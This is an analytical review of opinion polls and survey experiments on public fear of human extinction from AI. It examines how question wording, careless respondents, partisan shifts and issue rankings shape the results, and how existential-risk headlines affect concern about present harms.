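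The poll results are more similar when only the strongest answers are counted. In the ABC, Post and Ipsos poll, 33% of Americans saw a high risk, close to the 37% in Politico's poll who chose "significant" or above. UDN's *美67％民眾不認同川普放任AI發展*, a Taiwanese account of the ABC, Post and Ipsos poll, describes that third of Americans as those who answered "high" or "very high". The Argument's figure was somewhat lower, at 27%. The 2026 polls suggest that roughly a third of Americans regard extinction from AI as a serious prospect, and that perhaps another third will express some worry if a pollster asks.

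### What an answer may not mean

Survey researchers have long known that some people agree with whatever statement they hear. In an American experiment, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked half their respondents whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and asked the other half about the reverse claim. About 60% agreed with the first claim and 57% with the second. Since the two claims contradict each other, many people must have agreed because agreeing was easy.

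The Reuters/Ipsos question has this format, as do questions that copy the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. In a poll that year for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, 70% of voters agreed that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Respondents can agree because preventing extinction sounds like a good priority, and the question doesn't mention anything a government would have to give up for it. In the same poll, 76% said AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race.

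Advocates sometimes go further and put frightening examples in the question. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI could soon be "used in ways that are dangerous", and gave biological and nuclear weapons and the blackmail of users as examples. Of the 2,000 adults, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. Answering no means denying that such misuse is even possible, so it is surprising that only 63% said yes. Future of Life Institute (2025), the organisation behind the open letters of 2015, 2023 and 2025, found that half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". That condition matters because someone who expects proper safeguards can agree without being worried.

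In the Yahoo poll, 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 61% thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence". If everyone rated both statements, at least 14% of the sample (53 + 61 − 100) thought both were likely. Giving both answers can be reasonable. AI could destroy humanity without being smarter than people, since someone could misuse it. A person may also call two rival outcomes "somewhat likely", just as a forecaster might give each a 40% chance.

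Another pair of answers is harder to reconcile. In the same poll, 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. At least 24% must therefore have thought both this and the claim that AI would never surpass human intelligence likely. Some of them may have had a subtle view, but it seems more probable that many judged each statement plausible without comparing it with the last one.

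Careless answers are a different problem, especially in opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to take online surveys, often for small rewards. Some click through without reading. When Pew Research Center asked an opt-in sample in 2022 whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, 12% of adults under 30 said they were. Careless answers may also partly explain why 25% of YouGov's respondents said they were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, and 10% said the same of all nine extinction threats on its list, though some of these people were doubtless sincere.

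Random clicking inflates rare beliefs more than common ones. Suppose a tenth of a sample ticks boxes at random on a four-point scale, and the pollster counts the top two boxes. A true 5% becomes 9.5%, while a true 46% becomes 46.4%. The distortion is greater if the careless tenth always ticks the top box. In that case, Politico's 17% "almost certain" would mean that only about 8% of attentive respondents chose that answer.

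Careless volunteers cannot explain most of the concern, because it also appears in randomly recruited samples. Ipsos recruits the panel behind the ABC poll at random, and a third of respondents saw a high risk of extinction. Fox News drew its respondents at random from the national voter file, and live interviewers reached about three quarters of them by telephone. Its question had an unusual scale, with two answers for strong concern ("extremely" and "very"), two for weak or no concern, and no "somewhat" in between, so mildly worried people had to choose a side. The result was close to an even split.

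Many people also have no settled opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse used the term "non-attitudes" for the answers such people give because it would be rude or awkward not to reply to a stranger's question. In March 2026, 27% of Americans told Quinnipiac University Poll that they had never used AI tools. When pollsters give people an easy way to say they are unsure, a good number do. Reuters and Ipsos recorded 17% as unsure, and Demand Progress recorded 20%. In Quinnipiac's September question on human survival, the four levels of concern add up to 98%, leaving only about 2% without an opinion.

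### YouGov's second attempt

After its first poll in April 2023, YouGov received complaints from journalists and on social media that the survey had led people towards alarm. The question about the end of the human race came third, after one about AI overtaking human intelligence and one about pausing AI that quoted an open letter's fear of "profound risks to society and humanity".

YouGov ran a new poll within days. It dropped the question about AI overtaking people and moved the question about a pause after the one about extinction. It first asked about the end of humanity without naming a cause, then listed AI with eight other threats. Respondents could also say that it was impossible for AI to end humanity, and YouGov did not ask the 10% who did so how concerned they were.

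In both polls, 46% were at least somewhat concerned. This is good evidence that the original order had not created the fear, though it is weaker than it looks. The second poll had a margin of error of about 3 points, so it could have missed a small effect. YouGov also changed several things at once, and their effects may have offset each other. For instance, removing the mention of "profound risks" could have lowered concern, while mentioning the end of humanity at the start could have raised it.

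The second poll did find more concern when a cause was named. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race in general, 43% were at least somewhat concerned. A few questions later, 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing it, and 66% about nuclear weapons causing it. Logically, nobody should worry more about humanity ending through nuclear war than about humanity ending at all. YouGov compares this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. A named danger is easier to picture, and every poll in the table names AI, which may have raised the concern they recorded.

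People who used AI tools somewhat or very often were also more likely to be worried (63%) than people who never used them (37%). So unfamiliarity with AI does not seem to have frightened people in 2023, although frequent users tend to be young, and 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. The age gap was about as large for asteroids and alien invasion, but there was none for nuclear weapons or world war, so some of the gap may reflect how young people answer such questions. An age gap also appeared outside opt-in panels, in the ABC poll, where 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and older.

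### Trends and the change of parties

Few organisations have asked the same question about extinction more than once, so trends are hard to measure. YouGov has repeated a question about concern that AI could end humanity, and it reports the answers by ideology. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned, a small and uncertain difference. By 2026, concern had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

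In a longer series, Pew has asked each year since 2021 whether people feel more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, more excited than concerned, or equally both. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023 and was 52% again in June 2026.

The overall share of people mainly concerned about AI has been flat since 2023 because opposite changes in the two parties cancelled out. The share fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans and people who lean Republican, and rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats and people who lean Democratic. The parties were level in 2025, and Democrats were clearly more concerned for the first time in 2026. The largest changes were among liberal Democrats, who went from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, who dropped 14 points. Moderates in both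 parties changed little. Democrats also overtook Republicans in expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs.

In polls on whether AI threatens humanity, Republicans were more worried than Democrats in 2023 but less worried in 2026. In a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 70% of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 agreed that AI could threaten humankind, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters. The AI Policy Institute's figures that year were 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats. In the ABC poll of October 2026, 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24% of Republicans.

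Voters following their leaders may explain part of the change, but not all of it. Trump has embraced AI and called warnings about it a "hoax", as The Pulse of NH notes, and people with strong party loyalties are the most likely to pick up such signals. But Republican concern in Pew's series had already slipped to 55% in 2024, before Trump returned to office. Some people have also changed how they describe themselves since 2023, so the people who call themselves liberal in 2026 are not all the same people who did in 2023.

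Fox News found the reverse pattern in March 2026. Republicans (58%) and supporters of Trump's MAGA movement (61%) were among those most concerned that AI would take control of humans, and very conservative voters (63%) were the most concerned. Perhaps people who distrust powerful institutions respond more to the word "control" than to "extinction". Opinion may also have moved between March and September, when the warnings from AI companies and Trump's rejection of them became national news. No repeated poll question shows which explanation is right.

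The September warnings did not obviously make Americans more pessimistic about AI. Quinnipiac reported at the end of that month that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

### Other countries

In Russia, the pollster Russian Field and the website Naked Science asked 1,800 adults online in early November 2026 whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated. This wording avoids agreement bias, since a respondent who likes to agree has two opposite statements to agree with. In the report by Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), 18% called the fears definitely justified and 41% rather justified, while 31% thought them exaggerated and 10% could not say. (The newspaper writes that more than 60% called them justified, although its own figures add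 up to 59%.)

In Russia, 68% of people over 60 thought the fears justified, compared with 49% of those under 30. The pattern is reversed in the United States, where younger people are more worried than older people.

Much of the quotable British polling is about policy. YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults in January 2025 for Control AI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Of those surveyed, 87% would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60% favoured outlawing AI that is smarter than humans. Like the sponsors of the American campaign polls, Control AI had an interest in the answers.

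International surveys about AI in general show large differences between countries. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, the highest shares of any country surveyed, compared with only 16% in South Korea. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83% of Chinese respondents said that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos warns that its online samples in countries such as China are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. Its question did not mention extinction, and people who find AI useful can still fear its long-term consequences, so countries may differ less in their fear of extinction than these numbers suggest.

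### What people say they want

More Americans want AI development to slow down than want it to stop, but the balance depends on the choices a pollster offers.

| Poll | What respondents could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, early April 2023 | Support or oppose a six-month pause, after a sentence on the open letter and its "profound risks" | 69% support, 13% oppose |
| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | The same wording | 61%, 19% |
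| | No arguments on either side | 57%, 22% |
| | The letter, plus critics who said that it overstated the risks | 60%, 20% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Support or oppose a pause, with "some" technology leaders for it and others against | 51%, 25% |
| Politico, September 2026 (Blaze Media) | Pause because AI is good enough, continue because of the benefits, or don't know | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
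| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, or one of two further options | 30% stop, 47% slow down |

YouGov's second poll was a proper experiment, because it randomly assigned each of the three versions to a third of the sample. But only about 330 people saw each version, so each figure has a margin of error of more than 5 points, and the differences of 1 to 4 points between versions could be chance. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. The difference was larger between the two polls that used identical wording, where the figure fell from 69% to 61%. The first poll's timing, soon after the open letter, or the change in question order could explain the drop.

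Rethink Priorities, an American research organisation, suspected demand effects in YouGov's polling, meaning that respondents gave the answer they thought the researcher wanted. YouGov had told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Rethink Priorities told its respondents only that some had, and that others disagreed. Support was 51%, lower than in any of YouGov's versions but still twice as high as opposition. Leading language seems to have raised support by perhaps ten points, not enough to create the majority by itself.

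Politico's 48% is not directly comparable with these earlier numbers because its question gave reasons on both sides. In 2026, Harris voters preferred a pause to continued development by 58% to 28%. Trump voters were almost evenly split, with 44% for a pause and 40% against.

Quinnipiac's poll offered slowing development as a middle option, which 47% of adults chose. Another 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, so more than three quarters wanted to either slow down or stop. CBS News summarised its own September poll the same way, saying that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. A yes-or-no question on a pause leaves out the option of slowing down, and in 2023 most people who would have preferred that option probably answered "support".

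The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked about the speed of AI development without proposing any action. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% said it was too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said it was too fast. One interviewee, a 62-year-old Republican from Albuquerque, shared many of the usual worries about AI but was not bothered by the pace.

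More people support rules for AI than support delaying its development. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% opposed. Because the question mentions a drawback, this large majority is more convincing than most. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, the reason Trump gives for not slowing down. In the ABC poll, two thirds of respondents, including 54% of Republicans, thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI.

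*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported just before the midterm elections that more than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligence. It is easy to oppose a product that does not yet exist, and none of these questions asked people whether they would accept more expensive services, a smaller pension fund or China taking the lead in AI in exchange for stopping it.

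## How the fear ranks against other concerns

AI ranks well down the list in surveys that make people choose between issues or record the issues they raise unprompted, and extinction from AI ranks even lower. How low they rank depends on what people have to leave out to include them.

### What people name unprompted

When Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem in May, June and July 2026, under 0.5% said "advancement of computers/technology". In August and September, 1% did. Gallup interviews roughly 1,000 adults each time, so 1% is about ten people and under 0.5% is fewer than five.

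A score of about 1% doesn't necessarily mean complete indifference, because a cause with millions of committed supporters can score as low in Gallup's table as one that hardly anybody has heard of. In September, crime, education, abortion and terrorism each scored about 1%, as did the environment and climate change combined. Guns scored less than 0.5%. Americans have fought elections over most of these issues for decades.

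Answers to the question do change when events are large enough. Mentions of economic problems rose from 16% in July 2007 to 86% in February 2009, after the financial crisis, and mentions of war in the Middle East rose from 3% to 7% between July and September 2026.

### Choosing two issues

Jain reported that 27% of respondents to The Argument's voter poll thought extinction from AI was likely, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Of all respondents, 25% thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

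The 25% looks like a paradox, but it is almost exactly what would happen if the two answers had nothing to do with each other. In that case the share of voters who think extinction likely and leave AI out of their top two would be

27% × (100% − 6%) = 25.4%

About 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely ranked AI among their top two issues (2 in 27), compared with about 5% of all other voters (4 in 73). The published figures are rounded, so the two rates may be equal. People who expect AI to end humanity seem hardly more likely than anyone else to treat it as a leading issue, which is more surprising than the headline result.

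Voters could choose at most two concerns, so those who rank AI third are counted the same as those who rank it twentieth. The option covered AI in general, so some of the 6% who chose it presumably had jobs in mind. The question about extinction had no date attached.

### Importance to the vote

Before the November 2026 midterm elections, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters how important each of 16 issues was to their vote. AI ranked eleventh, with 44% calling it very important, and the economy ranked first, with 84%.

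Voters could call any number of the 16 issues very important, and the percentages imply that the average voter did so for about eight. The 44% for AI is therefore an upper estimate of how many people care about it as a voting issue, and its rank is more informative than the percentage. The table compares some of Pew's figures with the closest categories in Gallup's open question.

| Issue | Very important to vote (Pew) | Most important problem, September 2026 (Gallup) |
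|---|---|---|
| The economy | 84% | 31% (all economic problems) |
| Healthcare | 68% | 3% |
| Education | 62% | 1% |
| Immigration | 59% | 10% |
| Violent crime | 52% | 1% (crime and violence) |
| Abortion | 46% | 1% |
| Gun policy | 45% | Under 0.5% |
| AI | 44% | 1% (computers and technology) |
| Environment and climate policy | 41% | 1% |

AI scores much lower than the economy or immigration on both measures, but about the same as abortion, guns and the climate. That is respectable for an issue that barely existed in electoral politics four years earlier. However, the scores cover AI as a whole, including schools, deepfakes, jobs and electricity, not just the fear of extinction.

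Among Democratic voters, 54% called AI very important, compared with 34% of Republican voters. Some of that gap exists because Democratic voters call more issues very important in general. The average Democratic voter gave that rating to about nine of Pew's issues, and the average Republican to about seven. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports the same tendency in Gallup's pre-election survey, where the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest. The parties are closer when issues are ranked, with AI ninth among Democratic voters and twelfth among Republicans.

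Other surveys from the campaign found similar top concerns. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that the economy and living costs came well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey. In a CNN poll described in Antena 3's *Democrații au un avantaj de 10% în fața republicanilor* (2026), the only issues that more than a tenth of voters named as their main concern were the economy, government corruption (19%) and the state of democracy (18%). When Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staffers in April which three issues would matter most to voters, 93% included inflation and 6% included AI or data centres.

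### "AI and data centers"

Exit polls from the election itself produced what looks like a much higher number. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of the thousands of voters polled, though not the most crucial issue.

This result can't be used to measure fear of extinction, because the question joins AI to data centres, the warehouses full of computers on which AI runs. People who live near a data centre have reasons to object that would also apply to other industrial sites, such as a cement works. A voter who fears a superintelligent machine and a voter who fears a higher water bill would give the same answer. So would a builder who wants the work, since calling something a factor in one's vote doesn't show whether one supports or opposes it.

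*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% of whom opposed building data centres in their communities. The survey invited them to explain why in their own words. Harm to the environment came up in 28% of answers, damage to the quality of life in 15% and higher utility bills in 10%. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Only this last group is likely to contain many people worried about extinction, and the one answer quoted from it, which asks for AI to be better regulated and "proven safe" before any massive deployment, may or may not refer to that fear.

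CBS found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed having a data centre in their community, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. A general dislike of AI may therefore add to the local objections. But the exit poll can't separate that dislike from the local objections, or fear of extinction from other reasons for disliking AI.

The question format also matters, because an issue can be a major factor for half the electorate and the top issue for almost none of it. The AP Voter Poll interviewed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, and according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026), most of them named the economy or the state of democracy as the top issue facing the country.

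### Listing the causes of extinction

Healthcare and inflation don't threaten human survival, so AI's low rank against them doesn't show how people rank it against other possible causes of extinction. Some surveys therefore ask only about those causes.

| Survey | Respondents | Task | AI | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | Choose the likeliest cause from a list | 4% | Nuclear war, 42% |
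| YouGov, 2023 | British adults | Choose up to three from a list | 17% | Nuclear war, 55% |
| Elsey and Moss, summer 2024 | 1,452 British adults | Write down three | 9% | Climate change, 58% |

Rethink Priorities asked Americans to choose among five specific causes of human extinction, and AI came last at 4%, behind pandemics (8%) and asteroids. Allowing only one choice understates concern about causes that people tend to rank second or third. Still, AI's share was this low in a month when YouGov's American polls found 46% at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race.

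In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked people in Britain to name three things likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, without giving them a list to choose from. A language model sorted the replies into categories, and people then checked its work. Climate change and nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction (42%) were the most common answers, followed by pandemics (37%) and cosmic events such as asteroids (25%). Respondents named AI about as often as natural disasters.

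Nearly everyone in the open survey wrote down three causes, while YouGov's respondents, who chose from a list, seem to have ticked about two, so most causes should have scored higher in the open survey. Climate change did, at 58% compared with 38% in YouGov's, but AI scored lower, at 9% compared with 17%. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI until they see it on a list, and then find it plausible, or that they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly.

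Limited space for answers can also affect which concerns people name. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, were the most likely to mention AI, although the party's manifesto had not raised the danger. Elsey and Moss could not explain this, but noticed that the same voters were much less likely to mention climate change, which left room for another answer. Republicans in the American survey were similarly more likely than Democrats to choose AI (6% to 3%) and less likely to choose climate change.

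The coding also leaves out some fears that involve AI. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus may well write "man-made pandemic", which Elsey and Moss would have counted under pandemics. Their 9% probably consists mostly of people who were thinking of AI itself killing people.

A cause's place on the list shows little about how likely people think it is, since a person can name three causes and think all of them unlikely. In an earlier American survey that Elsey and Moss cite, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was around 15%, while the most common answer was about 1%.

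The only series of surveys over time comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to draw public attention to such risks. It asks Americans to list three events, in order of probability, that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, and counts respondents as "aware" if their list includes AI, robots or computers. It doesn't count "technology", which is too vague. Otto reports that the share of respondents counted as aware was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey, which came before the summer of 2026.

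Each survey had about 300 respondents, so the margin of error is around 3 points for the first figure and 5 for the last. The rise from 12% to 15% could be chance, but the rise from 7% to 24% is far too large for that. Part of that larger rise could still come from the sample, because the participants signed up through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money, and they may follow technology more closely than most Americans. Elsey and Moss also used Prolific but weighted the responses to match the adult population.

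Otto calls the method rough, notes that some participants contradict themselves or do not take the questions seriously, and does not think the 24% means much by itself. The label "aware" can also include people who know little about AI risk and exclude people who know a lot. Someone who has read three books on AI risk but considers nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more likely causes of extinction would count as unaware. The trend is more believable than the 24% figure, and it is the best evidence that Americans connect AI with extinction more readily than they did when ChatGPT appeared.

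### After the summer of 2026

Employees of AI companies published their open letter in July 2026, and in September the head of Anthropic called for slower progress. If such warnings change what people consider important, the change should appear in the answers to survey questions asked both before and after them.

Gallup's is the only one here that qualifies, and its September interviews began on the 1st, eleven days before the Anthropic essay. Its figure for technology rose from under 0.5% in July, when interviews ran from the 1st to the 19th, to 1% in August and September. This was not a new high, since results that Gallup (2026) published in May show that the figure had also reached 1% in December 2025 and April 2026, and had fallen back both times.

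Gallup's figure was 1% in both August and September 2026, the first time since at least November 2025 that it had been 1% two months in a row. Of the eleven monthly readings from November to September, four were 1% and seven were below 0.5%. If those readings fell in random order, the last two would both be 1% about one time in nine, so the pattern could easily be chance. Even if the rise was real, it could be as small as from 0.4% to 0.6%, because Gallup rounds its figures. That would be two more people in a sample of 1,000.

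None of the other measures settles the matter. The Argument polled voters before the summer, and Pew asked a different question after it. The Existential Risk Observatory's jump to 24% came too early to have been caused by these warnings. AI could have risen from a typical voter's tenth concern to the fourth between June and September, and Gallup's question would not have detected it. As of Gallup's September poll, the data do rule out a surge like those that followed the attacks of 2001 or the financial crisis.

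American workers did become more worried about their own jobs. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up 7 percentage points from a year earlier. Since the comparison covers a whole year, the summer's news may have had little to do with the increase.

### Why worried people rank it low

The simplest explanation for AI's low ranking is that people are more worried about the cost of living. In Pew's July 2026 survey, most voters wanted to hear congressional candidates talk about economic issues, specifically prices and affordability (Butler, 2026, *Economic issues are driving voter choice in 2026 midterms*). Such worries can crowd AI out of the answers to Gallup's question. But they can't explain why AI came eleventh in Pew's survey, where voters could call all 16 issues very important,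 or why it ranks low among causes of extinction, since the cost of living isn't one of the options.

Timing probably matters too, because many people who take the danger seriously expect it to be decades away. In a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, compared with 22% within 50. But AI came well behind climate change and nuclear war even in surveys that asked for causes of extinction over the next 100 years.

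Nuclear war does not fit this explanation well. It could happen at any time, and Americans rank it first among the causes of extinction. Yet Gallup's table has no category for it, and only 2% of people in September 2026 named war in general or the fear of war. Apparently even the most familiar and immediate threat to human survival does not become a political priority in an ordinary month. Much of the apparent indifference to AI may come from a general habit of not counting extinction threats as national problems.

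People may also rank extinction low because they feel powerless to prevent it. Rethink Priorities suggests that they dwell more on harms such as job loss because they can do something about them, such as planning how to adapt, whereas an individual can do very little about extinction. The fight over data centres fits this idea, since people can oppose a specific building through the local planning process. In Pew's autumn survey, 61% of voters disliked political leaders who support building data centres nearby, and only 8% liked them. Many people also seem to have no party to turn to. In July 2026, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy, though some of them may not have known what the parties proposed. None of these surveys tested whether people who feel powerless about AI rank extinction lower, so the explanation remains a plausible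 guess.

The evidence for shallow belief is better. The 27% of voters in The Argument's poll were barely more likely than other voters to rank AI among their top issues. If they had been firmly convinced that AI would probably kill everyone, one would expect a much larger difference. Similarly, Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that 72% of Americans worried about the negative effects of AI only a little or not at all in daily life, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. It did not ask how much they worried about anything else, so 72% may be normal. How much people worried was tied more closely to whether they expected AI to do net harm than to whether they expected it to cause extinction. Rethink Priorities itself wondered how far such questions bring out "pseudo-opinions", which are much like Converse's non-attitudes.

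Embarrassment could also explain some of these results, since people who expect extinction may prefer to mention a more ordinary worry, such as inflation, to an interviewer. Rethink Priorities tried to detect this by asking people how many *other* Americans thought extinction from AI within 10 years was at least moderately likely, on the theory that people are more willing to attribute an odd belief to others than to admit it themselves. The median guess was 13% and the average 18%, compared with the 9% who said they held the view. The gap is consistent with a little self-censorship, but equally consistent with people being bad at guessing what others think. Even the higher figure would leave extinction from AI a minority expectation.

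Jain's preferred explanation, which he and Kobe Yank-Jacobs gave in a discussion of The Argument's poll, is that the danger stays theoretical for voters who see no effect of AI on their own lives. The poll fits this explanation, since voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most present. In GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026), Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at Eurasia Group, expected AI to be "background music" in the campaign and to reach voters through concerns closer to their own lives: data centres, including their effect on electricity prices, and work.

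Experience can't fully explain the ranking, because few Britons have lived through a nuclear attack or an asteroid strike, yet both came ahead of AI in the open survey. All three dangers appear in films, but nuclear attacks and asteroid strikes have also left photographs and craters. There is no event that everyone agrees was a small version of extinction from AI.

If this explanation is right, opinion could change quickly after an accident. Jain compared the situation to the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that had protected abortion rights. Polls had shown that overturning Roe would be unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections until after it happened. Yank-Jacobs worried that opinion on AI would shift only after a crisis. Even then, voters' attention might not last. Pew found that by 2026 abortion mattered considerably less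 to Democratic voters than it had four years earlier.

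## Experiments on what raises or lowers public concern

Polls can record that people worry about AI, but they can't show what made them worry. People who read a lot about extinction probably differ from everyone else in age, politics and interest in technology, so a simple comparison would mix the effect of the reading with all those other differences. In a survey experiment, researchers avoid this problem by assigning participants at random to read different texts, or no text, and then asking everyone the same questions. In a large sample, random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except what they read. The people who read nothing relevant are the control group, and the estimated effect of a text is a subtraction:

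effect = average answer of its readers − average answer of the control group

Small differences between groups arise by chance even when a text has no effect. Suppose each group has 750 people, and answers on a five-point scale typically vary by about 1.1 points around the average. Chance alone would then produce a gap of more than 0.11 points about one time in twenty.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

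The largest experiments on extinction warnings tested a complaint about them. In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* asked people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI posed risks in the present. *Big bang, low bar* replies to that editorial and quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a similar view from Britain's House of Lords and argues that fear of extinction in wealthy countries can hide harms that people in poorer countries already suffer.

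Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restated the complaint as a formal argument:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment;
   - technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy and argue for regulating themselves;
   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
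   - political leaders aim their legislative proposals at AI that may exist one day.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.

Conclusion: talk of existential risk distracts from addressing those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so Swoboda and colleagues examined whether they are. They accept that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, in the year after ChatGPT appeared, but think ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm. Executives also dominate policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, where they usually play down risks. Frightening the public would be a risky way for a company to avoid regulation. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The second premise assumes that attention to one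 danger must reduce attention to another. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this, although they concede that some trade-offs are real.

They show that the critics have not proved their causal claims, which is different from showing that the claims are false. A few examples from California and Washington can't establish how talk of extinction affects politics in general. (One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risk.)

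Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives make individuals less concerned about immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered the studies, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. They recruited participants through Prolific, in samples balanced for gender and ideology.

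Each participant in the three treatment groups saw five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about existential risks, one about immediate harms such as bias, and one about AI's benefits. The control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated AI's capability of causing various outcomes, the likelihood of each within ten years, and how great its impact would be. The table compares people who read about existential risks with the control group. The P-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested 69 hypotheses, and three or four of those would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance alone.

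| Rating | Study and scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential harm | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability of causing immediate harm | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 (1 to 10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
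| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 (1 to 10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines made AI seem modestly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale, equivalent to about a quarter of readers moving up one step. Concern about immediate harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. In every group of the third study, participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated the immediate harms as more likely.

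Only one result supports the distraction claim, a fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms in the second study. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment and did not recur in the third study. Judging by the published figures, the third study makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely among Americans. That study included no Britons, so it could not show whether the earlier fall came from the British half of the sample. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates its results. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems.

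These experiments don't test Swoboda and colleagues' first premise, because it concerns companies, investors and legislators. They also provide little evidence about trade-offs. Participants can rate every danger highly, but a foundation can't fund every project, and a parliamentary committee has time for only so many hearings. The first two studies did include a ranking, but the published test of distraction uses the ratings. Critics such as the *Nature* editors worried mainly that talk of extinction diverts money or expertise. To find out whether it has, researchers would need to study grants, hiring and legislative calendars over several years.

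### Longer texts, and how long the effect lasts

Smaller studies have tested whole articles and videos, which are a stronger treatment than a few headlines. *Paper summary* describes a study by Georgiadis for the Existential Risk Observatory, which tested ten news items on 500 American and Dutch participants, 50 per item. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, both before and after seeing the item. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did.

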